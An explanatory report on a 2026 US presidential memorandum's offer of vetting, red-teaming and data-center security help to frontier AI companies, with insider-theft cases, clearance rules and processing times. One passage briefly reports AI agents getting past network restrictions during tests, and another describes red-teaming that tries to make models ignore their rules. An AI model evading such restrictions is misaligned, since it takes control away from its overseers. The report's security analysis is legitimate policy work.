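# Personnel vetting, joint red-teaming and data-center security in partnerships between government and frontier AI companies

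## The June 2026 memorandum and the terms needed to read it

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, is a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) in the US military and intelligence agencies. President Donald Trump signed it on June 5, 2026. Most of it covers how those agencies buy, test and use AI, but one paragraph, section 4(c), is about protecting the companies that build it. In that paragraph, Trump gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026.

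The four are the Secretaries of Energy and War (the administration calls the Secretary of Defense the Secretary of War), the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), who is to act through that agency's AI Security Center, and the Director of National Intelligence. They must consult the president's assistant for science and technology. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help:

- sharing threat intelligence, meaning what the agencies know about who is trying to break in and how;
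- joint AI red-team exercises, in which testers act as an adversary would;
- assistance with personnel vetting, the checking of people who hold sensitive access;
- joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for the nation's data centers;
- technical support like that which the government gives the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the US military.

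Vetting, red-teaming and data-center security would take the government furthest inside a company, since they involve its staff, its models and its buildings.

### What the officials must do and what they may do

In a presidential directive, "shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. Trump wrote in section 4(c) that the officials "shall develop partnerships", so they had to develop them, but he only permitted them to include vetting help, red-team exercises or data-center security. An agency that set up a channel for threat intelligence with two companies and did nothing else would have met the terms of the section. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that power them, but section 4(c) makes help for data centers optional.

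"Develop" is also a loose verb. An agency that opened talks with a company in September could fairly claim by October to have been developing a partnership. Section 5(e) is stricter. It requires officials to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and submit it to four named White House officials for review before publishing it. Section 4(c) requires no review, report or publication, and it sets no minimum number of partners. It also provides no money of its own, because the whole memorandum is subject to the availability of appropriations. A company that asks for help with vetting and gets none has no legal remedy under the memorandum, which creates no rights that companies can enforce in court.

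The word "willing" means that the duty falls on the officials, not the companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum likewise describes the partnerships as an offer. A company may decline altogether, and nothing in section 4(c) stops it from accepting threat intelligence while keeping the government out of its hiring. (Section 3(b), on ending contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, is a separate source of pressure.) A developer with weak security that declines the offer remains as exposed as before, and so does everyone who would be harmed if a hostile state copied its model.

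Trump's offer extends beyond firms that train models. The definitions at the end of the memorandum describe an "AI technology stack" that runs from chips and servers through cloud services to models and the applications built on them. A company that rents data-center space to an AI developer could therefore be a partner, and it may be more useful than the developer for physical security.

The public text may also be incomplete. Section 3(d) calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days (by September 3). Whether the annex addresses company partnerships is not public.

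### What has happened since the deadline

No public announcement of a partnership under section 4(c) has come to light, though several events from the same months could be mistaken for one. At the end of September, days before the deadline, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. The accord concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but section 4(c) lists none of these.

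On October 20 the NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) do something significant that their user did not intend, such as getting past network restrictions during a test. This is closer to the subject of section 4(c), since it is security advice from one of the agencies Trump made responsible for that section's work. But the agencies offered it to every organization that uses AI, and their press release doesn't mention NSPM-11. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the public page for the NSA center that Trump named in the section, lists partnerships with industry among the center's aims but doesn't name any companies.

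All this is weak evidence that nothing has happened. The NSA tends not to name its partners. In August, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary model-testing program, which is separate from section 4(c). The Energy Department and the intelligence director could likewise have made arrangements without announcing them. The partnerships may well exist, but outsiders have no record of them from which to judge whether they work. The evidence on vetting, red-teaming and data-center security therefore has to come from what companies already do and what agencies have done in other settings.

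### Earlier policy

Section 3(f) of Trump's memorandum rescinds the one it replaces, National Security Memorandum 25, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2024. The full title of Biden's memorandum includes the phrase "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that title and summarizes the memorandum as setting up governance frameworks and partnerships for responsible use and international collaboration. In June 2026 the White House said the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the agencies dependent on single vendors. Both administrations wrote partnership with industry into policy.

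Trump released the AI Action Plan in July 2025, between the two memoranda. Its three headings were accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure in the United States, and leading in international AI diplomacy. When the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, officials said they had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the plan, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

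### The agencies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military networks. It belongs to the Department of War, and its director, General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace. The agency announced its AI Security Center in autumn 2023. The CyberWire's *NSA will establish an AI Security Center* (2023) described the center's purpose as the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, puts the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with defense contractors. The staff Trump told to help AI companies therefore work alongside those who run the defense-contractor support that section 4(c) uses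 as a model.

The Energy Department's laboratories make it a sensible, if less obvious, choice. It oversees 17 of them. Three, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. These three have classified facilities and staff who know chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in detail. Horizon considers them possible sites for classified tests of AI models, and notes that Energy Department laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

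The Director of National Intelligence heads the office that coordinates U.S. intelligence agencies. In NSPM-11, Trump also told the director to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Some of that intelligence could directly help a company learn who is targeting its models, if the agencies find a way to share it.

The memorandum leaves out Commerce, the department with the longest public list of dealings with AI developers. Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses a model-testing center that was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Edwards describes CAISI as industry's primary liaison within the government for testing commercial AI, with more than 40 evaluations complete by May 2026. Horizon's guide records that some observers were surprised at how little the White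 House gave Commerce to do in NSPM-11 and in the executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publicly argued for a more central role for CAISI. Commerce can still test models, and the NSA's center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations, but a company may face two sets of government testers under different leadership. Trump told agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with industry, but only "when practicable".

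### The new names

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order is titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes its full text.

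As a result, the NSA's AI Security Center changed its name to the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC), and CAISI changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Agencies do not have to alter older documents, so NSPM-11 still uses the name "AI Security Center", and anyone searching for work under section 4(c) needs both sets of names.

Trump defined "Super Intelligence" by pointing to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in federal law, so the change of term does not imply a change in the technology. He also gave his science and technology assistant 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than any human. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts regard the government's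 term as more aspirational than accurate.

### Models, secrets and people

NSPM-11 contains eleven definitions, and none of them covers a frontier model, red-teaming or vetting. The meanings below are those in common use.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The part a company most needs to protect is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware without the filters, monitoring and account bans that the developer uses to limit misuse, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

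The only threat that Trump named in section 4(c) is a "malicious distillation attack", in which the attacker sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains his own model to imitate them, without ever accessing the original model's weights. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* links the phrase to a White House statement of April 2026 about Chinese laboratories that had sent millions of queries to American models. Guards at a data center and background checks on engineers make it harder to steal weights, but they do little to stop a customer from distilling a model through the ordinary public service. Shared intelligence about suspicious accounts is likely to help more against such attacks.

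Red-teaming has two senses, and "joint AI red-team exercises" could refer to either. In one, testers attack the model, for example by trying to get it to give instructions for a weapon or ignore the rules its developer set. In the other, they attack the organization that holds the model to see whether they could steal the weights. They send its employees fraudulent emails, probe its networks and perhaps try to walk into the building. The two exercises require different skills, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. A developer responds to a successful attack on the model with more training or better filters, and to a successful attack on the organization with changes to its computers, doors and working habits. A pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before public release, often includes red-teaming in the first sense but doesn't test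 whether the weights are safe from theft.

Classified information is information that the government has formally restricted because its disclosure could damage national security. It has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage officials expect disclosure to cause. A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. To see a particular piece of information, a cleared person must also need it for their work.

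Vetting, which is broader than clearance, means checking whether someone can be trusted with sensitive access, both before they start a job and while they hold it. Any employer can vet its staff within the limits of employment law, but an AI company cannot grant them security clearances. Most of its work doesn't require clearances, because the weights of a commercial model are ordinarily company property and not classified. An engineer without a clearance can handle those weights every day but may not read a classified account of how government testers got past the model's safeguards. When Trump offered companies assistance with "personnel vetting", he did not specify whether he meant help screening the people who handle the weights, help getting some of them cleared, or both.

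## Vetting and monitoring staff at AI companies

Security staff use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. An employee of an AI company already has a badge, a password and colleagues who will answer questions, all of which an outside hacker starts without. Two recent prosecutions in San Francisco concern engineers who had been hired by a leading AI developer, and give some idea of what a check before hiring can and cannot catch.

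### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port, behind a television in an executive conference room. On October 9 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer whom OpenAI had hired in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty.

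Alfozan's job let him enter the building and use the company's internal tools. It did not authorize him to enter the conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). About six weeks earlier, he had asked an internal AI assistant which rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met, according to the FBI's affidavit (Gioino, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data. However, prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI, and a photograph of a confidential term sheet on his phone (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden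 bug, US says*).

A routine check of the room turned up the device, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had filmed Alfozan near it on ten days in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on October 5 it filmed him checking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found a second recording board and his identity card. OpenAI says it also used its own AI to identify him. Prosecutors say the recordings cover about three weeks, so the recording went unnoticed for most of a month. Gioino asked OpenAI whether his earlier questions to the assistant had raised an alert, but had not received an answer when she published.

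The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) describes a strong and fairly ordinary Silicon Valley career. He has degrees from MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years, and has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020. He is also listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. If he already held that role in 2025, a careful check before hiring him would have found it, and OpenAI could have asked him about it. But the role alone would have been a poor reason to turn him down, since plenty of honest engineers invest in their home countries.

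Prosecutors stress contacts he had while at the company. They say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture, as The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reported, and with officials of the Saudi communications ministry in August and September 2026. A check in July 2025 could not have found messages sent in summer 2026.

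The case may be less serious than it first appeared. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage or acted for a foreign government, though they later said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. On November 24 a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). His lawyers describe him as an overcurious tinkerer. The court has set his trial for January 20.

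### The files from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and his work on its AI supercomputers gave him access to confidential documents about their chips, networking and software. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. His lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could open much of the same material (Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026)). The jury rejected this defense, but if the claim about access was true, many other people could have done the same.

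In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to a day short of twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's October article *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

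Press coverage of the trial and sentence gives few details about what first alerted Google, but the dates show that detection was slow. The uploads went on for nearly a year, and Ding still had his job seven months after they ended. In December 2023 he copied the material to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later. By then he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another, and prosecutors said he told Google about neither. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting his own company.

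Background checks in 2019 would have found none of this, because the first known contact with a Chinese startup came around June 2022. Checks during employment would have been more likely to find it. Google could have blocked or flagged bulk uploads to personal accounts, asked staff each year about outside work, and compared badge records with login locations. An employee can lie about outside work, but a company that discovers the lie has a simple reason to withdraw access.

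Export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens, so a company that vetted only "foreign persons" as that law defines them would never have vetted Alfozan. It would have vetted Ding when he was hired in 2019, but not after he became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before his uploads began.

These two cases are a biased sample. Applicants whom a company rejects after a background check never appear in a trade-secrets trial, so the court record shows mainly the failures of hiring checks. The cases support the narrower claim that a company that vets people only once will miss those whose circumstances or intentions change later.

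### What companies do now

Hiring checks can help catch applicants who lie about who they are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors in its stock-market filing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing and summarizes a Financial Times investigation into what the large companies do about such risks.

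Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risk. It has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI agent with nearly 24 years of service heads its corporate security. OpenAI separates private meeting rooms from public ones, with different access rules for each, and has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This is an old practice in intelligence work called compartmentation, in which people on one project cannot see or walk into another unless their work requires it.

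The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters report, cites the labor-data firm Revelio Labs, which calls counterintelligence hiring a new phenomenon at frontier AI companies. Most of the salaries range from $200,000 to about $500,000. The former officials know from experience how foreign intelligence services recruit people, but they no longer have their old agencies' files. A former CIA officer who now advises companies told Reuters that the companies still had "a long way to go".

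Nearly all of this information comes from the companies or from unnamed people close to them, and it doesn't include figures on how many applicants fail the checks or how many insiders the monitoring finds.

Former OpenAI employees give a less flattering account. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that staff had been raising security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Their most specific complaint was about a "monorepo", a single repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the five said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test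 models, and that the company did not always check the changes for security flaws.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, that the monorepo does not contain model weights, and that it now regularly reviews its internal tools. A spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed its security program "doing its job".

The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI was lax for years and recently tightened its security, and some evidence suggests that it did. In July 2026, outside researchers broke into employees' accounts and reached the company's monorepo, according to their firm, Hacktron AI. The next month, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Moving so many engineers at once suggests that OpenAI lacked confidence in its existing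 controls.

How a company organizes its code also affects vetting. If everyone can read nearly everything, the company has to vet everyone as though they handled its most valuable secrets.

### Graded vetting

Proposals for vetting staff at AI companies usually match the checks to the harm a person could do. US agencies already classify government jobs by potential harm, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that AI companies do the same. The article is mainly about foreign employees, but its reasoning applies to anyone with authorized access. The SL5 Standard for AI Security, written with the most capable state attackers in mind, also proposes graduated vetting.

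The example below uses a hypothetical company of 3,000 people. The headcounts, hours and error rates are invented, and the checks broadly follow Just Security's proposal.

The company begins by listing what it most needs to protect and who can reach it. For each job, the security team then works out the most harm one person could do alone. Seniority is a bad guide to this, since a junior engineer who administers the storage system may be able to copy the model weights while the head of sales cannot. The team should also cut unnecessary access before it vets anyone. If 200 people can copy the weights and only 40 need to, removing 160 permissions is cheaper than conducting 160 investigations, and it also protects against threats that an investigation would have missed.

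| Group | People | Worst harm one person could do | Checks before access | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General staff | 2,600 | Leak plans, messages or ordinary code | Identity, work history, immigration status, sanctions lists | On a change of role |
| Research staff | 360 | Misuse an unreleased model or reveal how it works | The same, plus travel, foreign contacts and outside business | Every two years |
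| Weight custodians | 40 | Copy the weights or disable safeguards | The same, plus finances, a detailed questionnaire and an interview | Every year, with automatic checks in between |

For research staff, Just Security borrows a test from the arms-export rules. The test checks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business ties. For the custodians, Just Security suggests adapting the government's guidelines for security clearances, which consider factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

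Suppose a check takes one hour for a member of the general staff, eight for a researcher and 40 for a custodian. The first round then takes 2,600 hours for the 2,600 general staff, 2,880 for the 360 researchers and 1,600 for the 40 custodians, or 7,080 hours in total. Giving all 3,000 people the custodians' check would take 120,000 hours, about 17 times more, and most of that time would go to checking people who could do only limited damage.

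Once people have access, the company monitors how they use it. Most industries log who opened which file. Just Security points out that this is not enough at an AI company, because an internal model can produce sensitive information on request, so the company should also log what employees ask its models and what the models answer. For example, no file log would contain the questions that OpenAI's assistant received about meeting rooms. To protect model weights, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national program to secure AI systems, suggests limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them and controls that stop any one person from changing them alone. Such limits work even against a custodian who has passed vetting.

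Repeat checks catch what has changed since hiring. The table gives their minimum frequency, but a new foreign business, a sudden debt or a move to more sensitive work should bring the next check forward. The company should also make it easy for staff to report concerns themselves, such as an odd approach from a recruiter or a threat against relatives abroad. The security team could hardly learn of these otherwise, and staff will not report them if they expect to lose their jobs.

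The last step is to remove access promptly when someone changes role, resigns or falls under serious suspicion, and to review what that person has recently downloaded. But closing Ding's Google login when he resigned would not have retrieved his copies, which had already been in a personal account for months.

#### False alarms

Monitoring and repeat checks also produce false alarms. Suppose that one of the 400 researchers and custodians is a thief, and that the checks have an even chance of flagging him and wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else. They will flag about 20 honest employees, and each flagged person has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of being the thief. Applied to all 3,000 people, the same checks would flag about 150 honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to ask questions or briefly pause someone's access, but very weak grounds for dismissal.

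#### What grading misses

Grading sorts people by the access their jobs give them, so it can miss cases like the one at OpenAI, where Alfozan's job gave him no access to the conference room. Anyone who can walk around an office, including cleaners and visitors, can leave a recorder in it, so a company still has to lock and search the rooms where it holds its most sensitive meetings. Executives also need attention, because they attend those meetings. A former security chief at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told Reuters that about 90 percent of the companies he knew ignored the risk of an executive falling prey to a spy.

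### What government could add

A company can verify a degree, search court records and read a candidate's public profiles, but it generally cannot tell whether an investor who has befriended an employee works for a foreign intelligence service, or whether a candidate's previous employer was a front. The government sometimes can, because it intercepts communications, runs informants and investigates espionage. For most applicants, however, its agencies would presumably have no counterintelligence records. The absence of a record would also be weak reassurance, because a foreign service planning to place someone in an AI company would prefer a person unknown to the FBI.

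A company could send an agency the names of candidates for its most sensitive jobs, with their consent, and the agency would search its records and recommend whether to give each person access. Just Security suggests that the sensitive information could stay with the government. The illustrative company would send 40 names at first and a few more each year, which an agency could manage. Sending the names of all 3,000 employees would take far more work and give the government a register of the entire staff.

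Threat briefings would be the simplest help to provide. Officials could explain which intelligence services are targeting AI companies, what cover stories their recruiters use and which kinds of employee they approach. A briefing need not name any employee, so it raises few of the legal problems that come with advice on individuals. It also helps honest staff, whom recruiters try to win over. However, the most specific warnings are often classified, so Nevo proposes faster clearances for key people in industry to let them hear these warnings.

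He also proposes a screening process for the industry, designed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which works on civilian cyber defense, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background investigations. Companies would not each have to design their own process, which would probably help small developers the most. The shared process would not, by itself, give any company access to government records.

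### California's law on investigative reports

Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs one common kind of background check. According to Just Security, the act applies when an employer uses a third party's investigative report on someone for employment purposes. The employer must tell the person in writing about the nature and scope of the inquiry and get their written permission. The person has a right to request a copy of the report.

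These protections are sensible in an ordinary background check, because they let an applicant discover that the investigator has confused him with someone else of the same name. They cause problems when the check is looking for ties to a foreign intelligence service. If a company hires a specialist firm to find out whether a candidate's last employer was a front for a foreign military, the candidate learns of the inquiry before it starts and can then ask to read the result. If he is an agent, he and the people who sent him find out what gave him away, and the next candidate they send will have a better cover story.

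Tom Lyons, of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. He believes employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. The act allows such checks as long as they are not secret, but a company may decide that a check it cannot keep secret is worse than none. It is hard to tell how often that has happened.

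Just Security proposes two remedies. In the first, the government would do the sensitive part of the check itself and give the company only a recommendation, so there would be no detailed report for the candidate to request. This could start under NSPM-11 without a new statute, though a court might still have to decide what a Californian employer owes someone it rejects on such advice. In the second, Congress would override the procedural parts of California's act, and of similar laws elsewhere, only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. That would give companies a firmer legal basis, but it requires Congress to pass a bill and a definition of "sensitive" that doesn't gradually expand to cover the whole workforce. Nevo also says better screening may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

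### Secret recommendations and the worker

Both remedies burden the worker, and a secret recommendation does so more. A candidate could lose a job without learning that his file confused him with a stranger who shares his alias, or listed a cousin's business partner as his own, and the mistake would stay in the file for the next employer. False alarms are a problem for government checks too, because if spies are rare, most of the people an agency flags will be innocent unless it is very accurate.

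The two San Francisco cases give a further reason for caution. Prosecutors told a jury that Ding had committed economic espionage, but the judge later reviewed the evidence in open court and found it insufficient. After Alfozan's arrest, the Director of National Intelligence spoke publicly of "foreign threats", but about five weeks later prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied. Officials may still prove right about Alfozan. But the government held both suspicions after criminal investigations, and a secret recommendation would not get the open review that Ding's case did.

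Even accurate advice intrudes on employees' privacy. To give it, an agency has to receive their names and perhaps their answers about travel, debts and relatives, and it may keep this information. Employees' consent means little when refusing means losing the job. People with family abroad would have to disclose and explain the most. A company that sells to the government, or hopes to, would also find it hard to ignore a recommendation, so officials could end up choosing who works on frontier models at a private firm. An administration could abuse that power against a researcher it disliked, and the researcher would have no way to show this had happened.

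Supporters of confidential checks can reasonably reply that giving the reasons for a warning can expose an informant or an intercepted channel, and that one mistaken hire among the staff entrusted with the model weights could lead to the model's theft. They can also argue that the burden would fall on a few dozen people, who could move to other work at the same company.

That reply supports keeping some of the evidence secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the recommendation. The agency could tell the person that it had advised against access, give a summary with the sensitive details removed, and let an independent reviewer with a clearance read the full file and hear the person's answer. Contractors' employees who are refused a security clearance normally receive written reasons and a chance to respond, so an AI engineer whose job involves no classified information could have fewer rights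 than someone applying for access to it. Outside applicants would be the most exposed, because companies seldom explain rejections and the applicants would have no reason to suspect that the government had played any part.

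## How industry staff get security clearances, and why it is hard

Before an AI company's staff can get security clearances, an agency or another contractor has to bring the company into classified work. The government then decides separately whether to clear the company and the employee, and the employee may see classified information only if both are cleared. Many engineers who could act on a classified warning never enter this process.

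### Clearing the company

A facility clearance is a government decision that a company is eligible to do classified work. It mainly concerns who owns and runs the company. The company needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises. The conditions for a facility clearance are mostly in *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the industrial security rule (part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations).

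Under that rule, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. It needs a sponsor, either the agency that wants the work done or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor can act once the company needs classified access to take part, even while the company is still bidding. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's July 2026 guide for contractors, lists the lack of a need for classified access among the main reasons sponsorship requests fail. A contract that merely requires staff to pass background checks does not create such a need, so accepting vetting help under NSPM-11 would not by itself qualify an AI company for a facility clearance.

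The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes these clearances for the War Department and 35 other federal agencies. Once DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, it sends the company a welcome email and the deadlines start. According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, the company has 20 days to send its governance documents, a chart of its owners, a security agreement with the government, a certificate about its foreign interests and a list of its key managers. By day 45 it must also submit the managers' fingerprints and requests for their background investigations.

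The people in at least three posts need clearances: the senior management official, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider threat program. One person may hold more than one of these posts. DCSA decides which other directors and managers need clearances, and the board formally excludes the rest from classified information. The definition of a key manager is broad, and Jones points out that it includes a silent investor who can veto board decisions.

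DCSA then looks for foreign ownership, control or influence, tracing ownership up through any parent companies and private equity funds. It wants a chart of companies that ends with whoever controls the ultimate parent, but firms often send a chart of their staff instead. According to the DCSA newsletter that Jones cites, the agency receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them because something is missing. It issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal year 2025.

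DCSA doesn't publish an average processing time. Undated Department of Defense slides give an average of 180 days, and about a year for companies that must first limit a foreign owner's influence. In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) set a much faster target of 14 days from receipt of the package for 90 percent of cases. That target depends on a new computer system, which DCSA expects to be fully working by the end of fiscal 2027. Jones, citing government auditors, puts the facility-clearance part of the system in fiscal 2028.

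### Clearing the person

The company's security officer can request a clearance only for someone whose work requires one. That person fills in a long questionnaire, usually the SF-86, about jobs, relatives, money, foreign travel, drug use and any criminal record. DCSA is introducing a simpler form, but had collected only a little over 300 of them by the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The report comes from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming federal vetting.

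Investigators check an applicant's answers against records. They may also interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, as a former intelligence executive explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

An official then decides whether the findings make the person too great a risk, a step called adjudication. The official applies the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, a public document that took effect in 2017. It has 13 headings: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each heading lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can reduce it. For example, a large debt counts against an applicant,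 but less so if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is repaying it. The official is supposed to weigh the whole person and resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

Even after a favorable decision, a person sees only what the holder of the information agrees they need for their work. Access to the most sensitive intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), requires further approval. People may read or discuss SCI only in a SCIF, an accredited room or building with protection against eavesdropping.

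After that the government keeps checking. Until recently it reinvestigated people every several years, but at the end of June 2026 DCSA replaced nearly all of those reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Computers now regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to what they find. The system has about 984,000 industry enrollments, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Someone with an unresolved alert often keeps working, but may be unable to move to a new contract or program until DCSA closes it, and DCSA has not given companies a deadline by which it will close alerts.

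### Current processing times

The table gives DCSA's latest averages for industry applicants, which ClearanceJobs reported after the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June).

| Level | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Adjudication takes longer than investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators would not touch the biggest delay.

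These totals are higher than DCSA's previous ones, but DCSA now includes every case, whereas its earlier averages left out the slowest tenth. Those averages were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in October to December 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The Performance Accountability Council's government-wide figures, which also leave out the slowest tenth, are lower, at 148 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 85 for the tier that includes Secret in January to March 2026. The council's targets are 75 and 40 days.

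The Performance Accountability Council's figures for the backlog conflict. Its main report shows DCSA's pending investigations rising from 101,000 to 121,000 between the second and third quarters of fiscal 2026. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows them rising from 98,000 in January to over 152,000. The two counts may cover different kinds of case, but neither document explains the difference or breaks the backlog down by clearance level. Both attribute part of the rise to continuous-vetting alerts that need an investigator. Those cases tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

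The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has found that official data on clearance times and on how well agencies accept each other's clearances are too unreliable for the Director of National Intelligence to use in overseeing the system. The figures on clearance times are good enough to show that a clearance takes many months, but small quarterly changes mean little.

#### "Months to hours"

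On June 16, 2026, DCSA official Mark Nehmer said that AI was taking parts of the vetting process from months to hours. He described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bringing the result to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). His claim is about separate tasks within a case, not the total time to get a Top Secret clearance. The averages in the table, which DCSA presented later, show that this clearance doesn't normally take only hours.

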